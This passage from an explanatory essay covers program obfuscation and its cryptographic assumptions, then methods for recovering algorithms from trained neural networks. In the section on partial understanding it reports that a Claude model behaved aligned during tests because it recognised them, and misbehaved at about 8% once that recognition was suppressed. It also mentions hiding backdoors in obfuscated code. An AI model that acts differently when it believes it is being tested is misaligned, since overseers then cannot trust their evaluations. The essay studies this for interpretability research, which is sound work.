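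A proof that an obfuscated program is secure in one use may not hold for another. Such a program may leak information that running it doesn't reveal, and Saxena and Wyseur distinguish leaks that help an attacker break the scheme the program belongs to from leaks that don't. They show that if nobody can approximately learn a program's behaviour by running it, some scheme that uses the program, possibly a contrived one, is secure when the attacker can only run the program but not when the attacker has its code.

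### Hiding a password

Programs that check a password are an important exception. A point function returns 1 on a single secret input and 0 on all others. Instead of storing the secret p, the program can store h = H(p), where H is a hash function that turns any input into a random-looking 256-bit string:

```
check(x): return H(x) == h
```

If p is a random 128-bit string, an attacker who has this code still has far too many possibilities to try.

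The proof is simplest if H is an ideal hash function that gives each new input an independent random output. The simulator, which has only a black box, picks a random string and gives it to the attacker as h. When the attacker asks for the hash of some x, the simulator runs the black box on x and returns h if the answer is 1, or another random string if the answer is 0. The attacker sees practically the same thing as with the real code, so it can't learn anything from the code that the simulator couldn't learn from the black box.

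Real hash functions are not ideal in this sense. Saxena and Wyseur credit Lynn and colleagues with the proof for ideal hash functions, and Wee with a proof that doesn't need them. They also mention "digital lockers", which Canetti and Dakdouk designed to return a whole message when given the right password, much like the program that decrypts a hidden section of itself.

The obfuscation is equally good if p is a four-digit PIN, but an attacker will find the PIN within 10,000 guesses. This doesn't violate the definition, because anyone with a black box could make the same guesses. A bank can limit the number of attempts on its own server, but it can't do this for a program on the attacker's computer.

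### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues also proposed a weaker goal that their proof does not rule out. An indistinguishability obfuscator, or iO, must satisfy the following for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ that have the same size and compute the same function, and for every efficient attacker A:

|Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1]| ≤ ε(|C₁|)

For example, one circuit might compute 12x as 4(x + 2x) and another as 8x + 4x. After obfuscation, nobody can efficiently tell which of them the programmer started from. (If one is smaller, the programmer can pad it with gates that do nothing.)

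This seems to hide very little, but it can hide a good deal in combination with other cryptography. Suppose G is a pseudorandom generator that stretches a 128-bit seed into 256 bits, and consider this program:

```
Q(x): if G(x) == s: return message, else return 0
```

If s is a random 256-bit string, almost certainly no x satisfies the test, since G has at most 2¹²⁸ outputs and there are 2²⁵⁶ strings. Q is then equivalent to a program that always returns 0, so their obfuscated versions look alike. Suppose the programmer instead picks a secret seed t and sets s = G(t), so that Q returns the message on input t. If this made the obfuscated program look different, someone could use the difference to tell outputs of G from random strings, which a secure generator doesn't allow. A reader who doesn't know t therefore can't tell the obfuscated Q from an obfuscated program that always returns 0,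 which would also be useful for hiding a backdoor.

Goldwasser and Rothblum proposed another definition, best-possible obfuscation. It requires that anything an obfuscated program reveals can also be learned from any other program of similar size that computes the same function. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) notes that this is equivalent to iO for efficient obfuscators.

Barak and colleagues showed why. Suppose someone has a rival obfuscator, R, that seems better than the iO. Padding C to the size of R(C) and applying the iO to both gives indistinguishable results, because the inputs have the same size and function. But anyone who has R(C) could apply the iO to it themselves, so the obfuscated R(C) can't reveal more than R(C) does. Applying the iO to the padded C is therefore at least as good as using R.

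### What indistinguishability does not guarantee

No obfuscator can hide behaviour that people can learn by running the program. If a program computes ax + b for secret numbers a and b, its output on 0 is b, and its output on 1 minus its output on 0 is a. If a spam filter blocks every message containing a certain word, a user can discover the rule from enough blocked and delivered messages. An iO also can't hide α in the program F, since every program equivalent to F reveals it.

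"Best possible" obfuscation may not be very good, either. Barak and colleagues point out that an iO certainly exists if its running time is unlimited. Such an obfuscator could find the smallest circuits that compute the same function as C and output the alphabetically first one. It would produce the same output for all equivalent circuits, so nobody could tell which one the programmer started from. *Exact Non-Identity Check and Gate-Teleportation-Based Indistinguishability Obfuscation are NP-hard* (2025) gives a similar construction.

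This search would be fast if P = NP, meaning that computers could find short proofs as easily as they check them. An efficient iO would then exist, even though secure encryption and pseudorandom generators would not. It would undo much of what practical obfuscators do, because the smallest circuit contains no fake branches or padded arithmetic. The definition of iO therefore doesn't guarantee that anything is hard to find, and the hardness in the argument about Q came from the generator G.

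### Obfuscation from four assumptions

Researchers proposed many iO schemes after 2013, but each depended on a new assumption made for the purpose, and other researchers broke several of these. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave the first proof that iO exists for all polynomial-size circuits if four older problems are hard.

| Problem | What the attacker must be unable to do | First stated |
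|---|---|---|
| Learning with errors (LWE) | Tell linear equations with a small error in each from random numbers | 2005 |
| Learning parity with noise (LPN), over a large field | Do the same when most equations are exact and a few are wrong by a random amount | 2009, with roots in the 1950s |
| Local pseudorandom generators | Tell the output from random bits, though each output bit depends on only a fixed number of seed bits | About 2000 |
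| SXDH | Tell gˣʸ from a random element after seeing gˣ and gʸ, in either of two groups linked by a pairing | 2005 |

Linear equations without errors are easy to solve by eliminating one unknown after another. In LWE, each elimination combines the errors, and they soon become large enough to hide the answer. In LPN, an attacker could try to pick only correct equations. But with 10,000 unknowns and one equation in 100 wrong, the chance that 10,000 randomly chosen equations are all correct is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. SXDH concerns groups such as the points on certain elliptic curves, where x and y are secret exponents. A pairing takes one element from each of two groups and in effect multiplies their exponents.

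The construction depends on this multiplication, which can be done only once. Earlier work had reduced the problem to building a generator whose outputs never require multiplying more than two secret values. Local generators don't meet this requirement, because an output that depends on five seed bits may require multiplying all five.

The solution of Jain and colleagues is to publish the seed σ in a masked form:

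b = sA + e + σ

A is a public table of random numbers, s is a secret much shorter than σ, and e is zero in most positions. LPN implies that b looks random. σ equals b − sA except where e is nonzero, so each output of the generator can be written as a formula in s, apart from those errors. Because s is short, the designer can multiply its entries together in advance and store the products as part of a new secret seed. Each output then needs products of at most two stored values. If one seed bit in 100 has an error and each output depends on five seed bits, about 5% of the outputs are affected, which is few enough that a compressed set of corrections can repair them.

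The theorem assumes that the problems are subexponentially hard, meaning that attacks need at least about 2^(λᶜ) steps for some constant c above zero, where λ measures the size of the problem. This is a stronger assumption than the absence of a polynomial-time attack. Proofs of this kind usually go through the inputs one at a time to replace a program with an equivalent one, and lose a little security at each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin later avoided this loss for programs whose equivalence has a short proof, according to *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures*, but not every equivalent pair is known to have such a proof.

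The list of assumptions has also become shorter. *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop* (Suegami, 2025) lists two successors. In 2022, Jain, Lin and Sahai removed LWE and replaced SXDH with a related assumption about pairings. Ragavan, Vafa and Vaikuntanathan then replaced the local generator with a second variant of LPN. All three versions still need pairings, which a large quantum computer could break. Schemes meant to resist quantum computers exist, but they depend on newer assumptions. *Registered Attribute-Based Encryption with Publicly Verifiable Certified Deletion, Everlasting Security, and More* (2026) describes one recent candidate, which uses a new problem called Equivocal LWE.

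### Longer than the lifetime of the universe

An obfuscated program can be enormous even when its size is polynomial in that of the original. In one early line of constructions, size grew as the original size to the power 10.92, which later work reduced to the fifth power. Even at the fifth power, a program of 1,000 units grows to 10¹⁵ units, before counting any constant factor.

*Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) removed one of the worst bottlenecks. Many schemes start from functional encryption, which lets the holder of a special key compute C(x) from an encrypted x without learning anything else about x. To turn this into an obfuscator, earlier schemes ran the encryption procedure inside itself once for every input bit. Diamond iO multiplies matrices instead, which the team estimates makes this step at least 2¹¹⁸ times as fast.

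But in the June 2026 revision of the paper, Suegami and colleagues still call iO "far from practical". The improved step now accounts for less than 10⁻³¹ percent of the estimated time to run an obfuscated program. Even if that step took only a nanosecond, the whole run would take more than 3 × 10¹⁶ years, over two million times the age of the universe. In 2026, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin called the running times "literally galactic", though he thinks researchers and AI tools could now reduce them by orders of magnitude (quoted in Unchained, *Vitalik Buterin calls obfuscation the final boss of cryptography*).

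Suegami's team, Machina iO, is part of the Ethereum Foundation. The measured figures come from much smaller tests. Zero Knowledge's *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?* reports that obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take over six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file. If the circuit has four input bits and one output bit, a table of all its outputs fits in two bytes. The table would be a perfect obfuscation, since it reveals nothing except the circuit's behaviour.

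If these figures came from the version that Suegami presented in mid-2025, they were not for a complete obfuscator. That version hid only a fixed key instead of a whole circuit, could do only linear operations on the hidden data, and used security settings that Suegami thought might be too optimistic. In November 2025, *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO* (Suegami and Bottazzi, 2025) still listed several components that needed practical implementations. PSE's roadmap for the project, *Machina iO*, set a target of 64 input bits for the third quarter of 2026. An obfuscator at that scale could handle functions whose full table of inputs and outputs would be impractically large.

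### AI attacks and the assumptions

The main evidence that these problems are hard is that capable people have tried and failed to solve them efficiently. No one has proved any of the four assumptions, and a proof of any of them would also prove that P ≠ NP. LWE has some additional support, because a fast method for solving random LWE problems would also give approximate solutions to the hardest cases of a well-studied problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

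People's failed attempts to break a scheme are weaker evidence that it is secure now that AI systems can find attacks that people missed. In July 2026, Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack on HAWK in 60 hours. HAWK was a candidate US standard for digital signatures that had survived two years of expert review. The attack effectively halves HAWK's key strength, so breaking a key that was meant to take 2¹²⁸ steps would take about 2⁶⁴.

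This attack doesn't break any of the four assumptions. HAWK also uses lattices, but it relies on a different problem, finding the rotation that turns one lattice into another. Even if an equally strong attack on LWE were found, the theorem would still hold, because halving the exponent leaves the security subexponential. Designers would have to use larger numbers, which would make iO even slower. Refuting one of the assumptions would take a much faster attack, one that beat 2^(λᶜ) for every c above zero.

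The attempts at practical iO rely on newer assumptions, which people have had far less time to attack than the four in the 2020 theorem. The security proof for Diamond iO needs LWE, a stronger variant called evasive LWE, and all-product LWE, which the team introduced in 2025. Two groups published attacks on forms of evasive LWE that same year. Suegami argues that rounding some values, or using a fixed and honestly designed pseudorandom function, prevents these attacks, and the team explains why an older attack doesn't apply to all-product LWE. However, an AI system might find a weakness in the newer assumptions as quickly as one did in HAWK.

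## Recovering algorithms from trained networks

An ordinary trained network is hard to read even though nobody has obfuscated it, mainly because an analyst doesn't know which of its values to treat as variables. Someone decompiling a program can usually assume that a register holds one value at a time, so they only have to work out what that value means. But a neuron in a trained network may hold parts of several features at once.

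### Why single neurons mislead

The network of Elhage and colleagues that compresses five numbers into two shows the difficulty on a small scale. Suppose training has spaced the five features' directions 72 degrees apart, with feature 1 along the first neuron's axis. When fully active, features 1 to 5 add 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to that neuron. A value of 0.31 could therefore come from feature 2, feature 5 or a weakly active feature 1.

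Reading both neurons together solves this if only one feature is active. The network computes how strongly the pair of values points in each of the five directions. When only feature 1 is active, this gives the same five numbers as before. Subtracting 0.31 from each and replacing negative results with zero leaves feature 1 at 0.69 and the rest at zero. (Slightly longer directions would bring the 0.69 up to 1.) But if features 1 and 3 are active together, both come out as zero, and feature 2, which is absent, comes out as 0.31.

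Such mistakes matter less in a layer with thousands of neurons, which has room for far more directions that barely overlap. But nothing in the weights marks which directions the network uses.

### Looking for better units

A sparse autoencoder is a second network meant to learn these directions from examples. It represents a layer's activations as a combination of entries from a large dictionary, and training limits how many entries it uses at once. Ideally, each entry stands for one feature.

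The dictionaries can be so large that testing every possible connection separately takes too long, and *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) treats their size as the main obstacle to finding circuits. The reconstruction also loses information. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, cite an experiment that replaced one layer of GPT-4 with a dictionary of 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as GPT-4 had after 10% of its training. Features can also split, so that one entry in a small dictionary becomes several in a larger one. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) gives this as one reason such methods don't yet provide a standard way to divide a model into mechanisms.

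A dictionary describes a layer's values, but not how the network computes them. Researchers therefore train transcoders, which imitate a layer's calculation using features that are mostly inactive. They can then draw an attribution graph, which shows how much each active feature contributed to later features and to the output on one prompt. People have to label the features, which is laborious, so *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models instead. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that even a fully labelled graph records how strongly one feature influenced another but not by what function, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone.

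Parameter decomposition divides up a network's weights instead of its activations. It represents a table of weights as a sum of simple pieces, each of which reads one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the first version of the method. According to that paper, standard ways of factoring a table into such pieces can't find mechanisms in superposition. The first version used a lot of memory because every component was as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) reduced memory use by storing only the two directions for each piece. For a table of 768 by 3,072 weights, this takes 3,840 numbers per piece instead of about 2.4 million.

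### A network that adds on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-known recovery of a complete algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network has one attention layer, which combines information from different positions in the input, followed by a layer of 512 neurons.

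The researchers trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon memorised these but got most other pairs wrong. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

The trained network places each number on a circle, at an angle of w times the number, where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. It stores a point as its cosine and sine. To add the angles for a and b, it uses two identities from trigonometry:

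cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The wrapping at 113 needs no extra step, because adding 113 to a number turns its point through k full circles. The network then gives every possible answer c a score, using a third identity:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

For each c, cos(wc) and sin(wc) are constants that the output weights can store. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer.

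A single circle would barely separate the correct answer from some wrong ones. With k = 14, the correct answer scores 1 and an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5, an answer wrong by 8 scores about 1.4, and an answer wrong by 1 scores about −2.

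Nanda and colleagues tested this explanation and found that the output weights depend almost entirely on ten directions among the neurons, a cosine and a sine for each circle. Along each direction, the predicted formula accounts for 93% to 98% of the variation in the network's values. Keeping only those ten directions halved the loss, while removing only those ten raised it to 5.27, worse than guessing at random.

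For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula using a single circle explained at least 85% of the variation in the neuron's output. Replacing these neurons with their formulas raised the loss by 3% and didn't affect accuracy. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the final scores made the network much worse, while removing all the other frequencies reduced the loss by 70%.

The researchers also used the explanation to study training, by measuring how well the network performed with only the five frequencies. They found that the circular algorithm developed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes, before the sudden improvement, which came when training removed what was left of the memorised answers.

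### A different algorithm for the same task

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and called the method above the Clock. A network with fixed attention appeared to use a different method, which they called the Pizza. It also places a and b on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them.

On an ordinary clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 3 lies on the line from 2 to 8, as do the midpoints between 12 and 4 and between 6 and 10. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, so the network can find the sum from the line on which the midpoint lies. This fails for numbers opposite each other. The midpoints between 1 and 7 and between 2 and 8 are both the centre of the clock, although the sums are different.

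The Pizza's score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor becomes small when a and b are nearly opposite, whereas the Clock's score doesn't depend on the distance between them. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one circle in the network with fixed attention, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the resulting scores, while the Clock formula explained 75%. One circle alone gave the right answer 33% of the time, but three together gave it 91% of the time, because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't opposite on another.

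In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues dispute that the networks differ. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, the values entering the neurons form the disc of midpoints that was supposed to distinguish the Pizza. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise in practice.

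McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, had already proposed a more abstract description, in which the Clock and the Pizza are two implementations of one algorithm. Each group of neurons with the same frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the correct answer is in every set. This resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. For instance, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13.

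All these researchers agree about the circles and the frequencies, but they disagree about how the network computes the sum from two points on a circle. Even the strict tests from 2023 didn't resolve this.

Choosing the wrong variables can also make a simple algorithm look complicated. In networks that multiply modulo a prime, earlier analyses had found every frequency in use, with no obvious pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that a pattern appears in the same weights once each number is written as a power of a fixed base. Modulo 7, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 6 by 5, one can add their exponents, 3 and 5, to get 8, subtract 6 because the powers repeat after six steps, and look up the second power, which is 2. The network likewise turns multiplication into addition on a circle.

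### Automatic decompilation

Each of these recoveries took people a lot of work. One researcher tried to train a decompiler for neural networks using Tracr, a compiler that turns programs into the weights of transformers that carry them out. The programs are written in RASP, a small language for describing what transformers can compute. The researcher generated random programs, compiled them, and trained another transformer on about 550,000 examples to translate the weights back into source code.

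In the researcher's tests, 91% of the recovered programs ran, and 73% of all recovered programs behaved like the original. Only about 26% had the same text. The 73% figure is a fairly demanding measure because it counts whole programs. The test programs came from the same random generator as the training examples. Tracr couldn't compile most of the generated programs, so the researcher excluded those, along with the largest networks.

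Compiled networks are easier to decompile than trained ones. Tracr keeps variables separate, without superposition, and the weights it produces form regular patterns among many zeros. A compiler can also produce as many pairs of source code and weights as are needed for decompilation, while nobody has the source code of a trained network. Finally, a trained network may lack the short program that every compiled network has behind it. Size is also a problem, since this decompiler had roughly a thousand times as many parameters as the networks it could decompile.

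In *Opening the AI Black Box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) extracted programs from small trained recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a state forward. Their method looks for a way to write the state as a few whole numbers, records how each input changes them, and searches for a short formula that gives the same changes. It produced working Python code for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. All the tasks had exact rules, so these networks were much more likely than a language model to contain such whole-number variables.

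Automated work on language models has mostly focused on finding circuits. *MechRL* (Khadka, 2026) uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding good results, to find circuits in GPT-2 small. The model has about 32,000 connections between its main components. An ordinary attribution method first selects 3,000 of them for each behaviour. An agent then removes connections in batches. It receives a reward for making the circuit smaller and a heavy penalty if the circuit's output moves too far from the full model's.

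After training on twelve versions of three behaviours, the agent found circuits for seven new ones. With a little extra training on each new behaviour, it found circuits with between 290 and 700 connections. Researchers had already identified important components by hand for six of the new behaviours, and the agent's first attempts included nearly all of those components. But Khadka automated only the search, which produces a list of the connections that matter, and someone still has to work out what they compute.

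### How much of a language model has been explained

At Anthropic, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied attribution graphs to Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's commercial models. They reported in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) add in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* that the graphs don't fully explain why attention layers focus where they do. The general connections between features are also so noisy that researchers have to draw a new graph for each prompt.

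Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead trained language models to be easier to read. They forced most of the weights to be zero, leaving about one in a thousand nonzero in the sparsest models, so each neuron has only a few connections. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

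One task is to close a piece of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. A neuron near the start of the model detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention layer uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value, which determines the closing mark. The task uses nine of the 41 connections between the circuit's four main components and the rest of the network.

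Another circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the text so far, and checks whether the average exceeds a threshold. If this explanation is right, the model should treat a long nested list as a flat one, because two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens but only 0.02 over 100. The model did make this mistake, as did ordinary models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because nobody had used those long lists to construct it.

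Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple and explained them by hand, spending about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, so the researchers don't expect to train leading models this way, though they have had some early success in linking sparse models to ordinary ones.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) measured coverage without first choosing a task. They picked nonzero weights at random, set each to zero, and noted where in a text the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short Python function to describe those places. A weight passed if it kept at least 75% of its usual effect when active only in the places the function described, and at most 25% when active only elsewhere. The table gives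 the percentage of weights that passed.

| Model | On the text used to write the description | On new text | Reliably, on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, trained on simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Even the successful explanations cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes. Superposition makes single weights a poor unit of analysis, so the low figures for ordinary models don't show that those models can't be explained.

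Bushnaq and colleagues applied parameter decomposition to an ordinary language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed all the weight tables in those layers, but not the ones that convert tokens into numbers and back. The method produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needs an average of 205 for each token. Many of the pieces respond to recognisable types of text, such as opening brackets.

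The decomposition is far from exact. With only the pieces that the method marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The team also studied only a few behaviours in detail. In one test, they edited a single piece to make the model complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and had fewer side effects, and the team had deliberately chosen an easy case. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose parameters anyone can download, is about 45,000 times as large as the model they decomposed.

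### What interventions can miss

Researchers usually check a circuit by intervening in the network. They may remove the circuit to see whether the behaviour disappears, or remove everything else to see whether the behaviour remains. The result can depend heavily on how they remove these parts.

In an example from Bushnaq and colleagues, their model predicts `>` with a probability of 0.547 after the text `< u , v`. A circuit of 14 pieces is enough to make this prediction when a simple check removes all the supposedly unneeded pieces at once. A stricter check lets an adversary remove any combination of the unneeded pieces, wholly or partly, to do as much damage as possible. Under that check, the circuit needs 158 pieces.

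The simple check can also miss parts that matter. When the team removed the pieces of the 158-piece circuit that produce the first attention layer's output after the initial one, the full model's probability for `>` fell to 0.015. Under the simple check, the circuit without those pieces still predicted `>` with a probability of almost 1.

Faithfulness, the usual score for comparing circuits, can be misleading too. It measures how closely a circuit's output matches the full model's when activations from another prompt replace the signals outside the circuit. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of circuits with equal numbers of components or connections, and tested how often each circuit gave the expected answers on new prompts. For circuits from four automated methods, the circuit with the better faithfulness score gave the expected answers less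 often in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the method.

One reason is that the replacement signals give the circuit inputs it wouldn't receive in normal use. When Geng and colleagues restored some of the original signals in 100 selected cases, the score then ranked the better circuit higher in 96. The type of replacement also matters. In a task about comparing years, they made pairs of circuits through small and large edits to a known circuit. The score ranked the wrong circuit higher in 4.4% of pairs when the replacements were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. The test on new prompts also replaces signals outside the circuit, so it isn't a perfect standard either.

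### Replacing the network with its explanation

A more demanding check is to replace part of the network with the formulas meant to explain it, as Nanda and colleagues did with their 433 neurons. If the formulas are badly wrong, the network's answers should get worse. But a replacement can give the right outputs without working like the original.

Bushnaq and colleagues describe an extreme case in which someone makes up a separate component for each training example, designed to give the network's output on that example. Together these components would reproduce the network's outputs on all the training data, but they would only be a lookup table and would reveal nothing about the network's method. The strict check rules this out because an adversary could switch on the components for other examples and spoil the output.

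Under the strict check, their own decomposition holds up fairly well when the adversary has 20 steps to find a damaging combination, but with 160 steps the model's output bears almost no relation to the original. A perfect result might not be desirable, since an adversary can add up tiny effects from parts that hardly matter. The researchers don't know how robust a good explanation should be.

### Compact proofs

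Testing a network on some inputs can't guarantee how it behaves on others, but a proof can. For modular addition, running the network on all 12,769 input pairs proves exactly how accurate it is, without requiring any understanding of how it works. A shorter proof has to use the network's structure. For instance, if a group of neurons provably computes a certain formula to within a known error, the proof can use that formula instead of checking every pair.

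In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) studied small transformers that find the largest number in a list. They used explanations of how the networks work to prove guarantees about their accuracy, and compared 102 kinds of proof by length and by the accuracy each could guarantee. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the network, and more faithful explanations gave stronger guarantees. A proof can therefore test an explanation, because a vague or mistaken explanation won't support a short proof with a strong guarantee.

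The main difficulty in proving a network's accuracy from an explanation of how it works is that the explanation leaves things out. In a test, small unexplained errors mostly cancel, but anyone writing a proof has to assume that they all make the result worse, unless they can show otherwise. These allowances add up with each step until the guarantee becomes worthless. A proof of accuracy also doesn't show that its explanation is the only one that fits.

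Language models have far too many possible inputs to check every one. A proof that a model answers correctly would also need a precise definition of a correct answer, which is easy to give for addition but not for most of what people ask a language model to do.

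## Whether success with binaries carries over to large networks

Olah's comparison between networks and binaries is the start of a hopeful argument with three premises:

1. A trained network is a program for an unusual machine.
2. People eventually manage to understand very large programs.
3. AI agents can now do much of that work cheaply.

If all three premises are true, people should be able to understand large networks as well. Olah proposed the first two in 2022, and the third became plausible when agents began to decompile whole video games. Each premise has good evidence, but much of that evidence depends on properties of software that networks don't share.

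### Programs without programmers

A network's parameters and architecture specify a procedure that a computer can execute exactly, so the first premise is literally true. But reverse engineers also depend on the habits of the people who write software.

*Analogies between Software Reverse Engineering and Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that Yona tries to think about a program as its author did. He asks how a behaviour could reasonably be implemented, and which way this programmer would have chosen. A network has no author to imitate, and training often finds solutions that people wouldn't. Sharkey and colleagues cite image classifiers that rely on an elephant's hide more than its shape, and others that recognise fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. An analyst who searched such a network for a fin detector would be looking for the wrong thing, and would have no source code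 to check against.

Programs also share code. Once someone has identified a common library function, a service like Lumina can label it in other binaries. Two networks that start training from different random numbers have no identical parts, so researchers have to label each one separately. (Models fine-tuned from the same original are an exception, since old labels may still be good first guesses.)

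Nanda's notes describe data formats as a big difference between software and networks. A PNG file always stores the image's width in bytes 17 to 20 and its height in the next four, so an analyst can follow those eight bytes through a program. A language model's input is just as well documented, but no manual lists the directions in which its later layers represent, say, the subject of a sentence.

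Finding these directions may be easier than most researchers have assumed. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition, an example he and Olah found in InceptionV1 in which a car feature seems to spread over several dog neurons. Cammarata now thinks that no later neuron uses that combination, and he attributes the network's messy late layers to faults in its architecture and to weak tools. In a network of the same size, trained on the same data but with ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

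Cammarata also audited Qwen3-32B, a modern language model, counting each neuron's positive and negative sides separately. About 90% of these sides had one main function, another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Many functions that looked unrelated had developed from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself".

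In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure. The new audits are preliminary, and their percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and what counts as one job. Knowing when a neuron activates also doesn't reveal what later neurons do with the result. If the finding holds, though, researchers can study neurons directly, without a dictionary that loses information.

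### Large programs, partly understood

Nanda was surprised to learn from Yona that people who come to understand an operating system rarely do so by decompiling all of it. Experience with large binaries therefore supports the weaker conclusion that people can answer many specific questions about a large network.

A partial understanding of a network is sometimes enough. Nanda, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind give an example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Anthropic's tests of its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 found no misaligned behaviour, but only because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with this recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. They had found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and understood little else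 about what the model was doing.

Partial understanding doesn't help as much with questions about what a model would never do. In the discussion of the 2025 essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, one critic argues that answering even a single question perfectly requires showing that no hidden structure anywhere in the model invalidates the answer. Reverse engineers have the same problem, because a function they haven't read may contain a backdoor. Their successes therefore don't show that the problem can be solved in networks.

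In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that a large model can be explained in detail. They compare AI models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracing every molecule. An advanced model's weights fill terabytes, while a person can hold perhaps a paragraph in mind. They argue that if a paragraph could capture the model's behaviour, a far smaller model could probably have done the same job. A summary also tends to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

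They support this with two examples from earlier research. Researchers found a convincing pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT, but the pattern vanished on another dataset. A DeepMind team spent months finding the parts of the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla involved in one task, but those parts performed less well when the task's format changed slightly.

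The argument about size is convincing against short explanations, which Olah never expected, but weaker against a long explanation that people consult a page at a time, like an operating system's documentation. The worry about unusual cases applies to both, since even a long explanation may cover only typical behaviour. Christopher Potts, in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, and biologists aren't discouraged from studying those. His reply is a good reason to try to understand networks, but it doesn't show how far the attempt will succeed.

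Magin pointed out in reply to Nanda's notes that even the partial understanding of binaries depends on decades of tool-building. IDA or Ghidra may take hours to process a large file before an analyst reads any of it. Further analysis can replace a familiar cluster of instructions with a single idea, such as "copy this string". Magin thinks interpretability researchers have more to learn from this automation than from the habits of human experts.

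Magin also expects one step to be harder in networks. Compilers usually save space by storing a function once and calling it from many places, but a network may have a separate copy wherever it needs one. If Magin is right about the tools, it is fairer to compare interpretability today with binary analysis before IDA and Ghidra existed. The lack of such tools would explain some of the slow progress, and agents might build them much faster than people built the ones for binaries.

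### Agents as interpretability researchers

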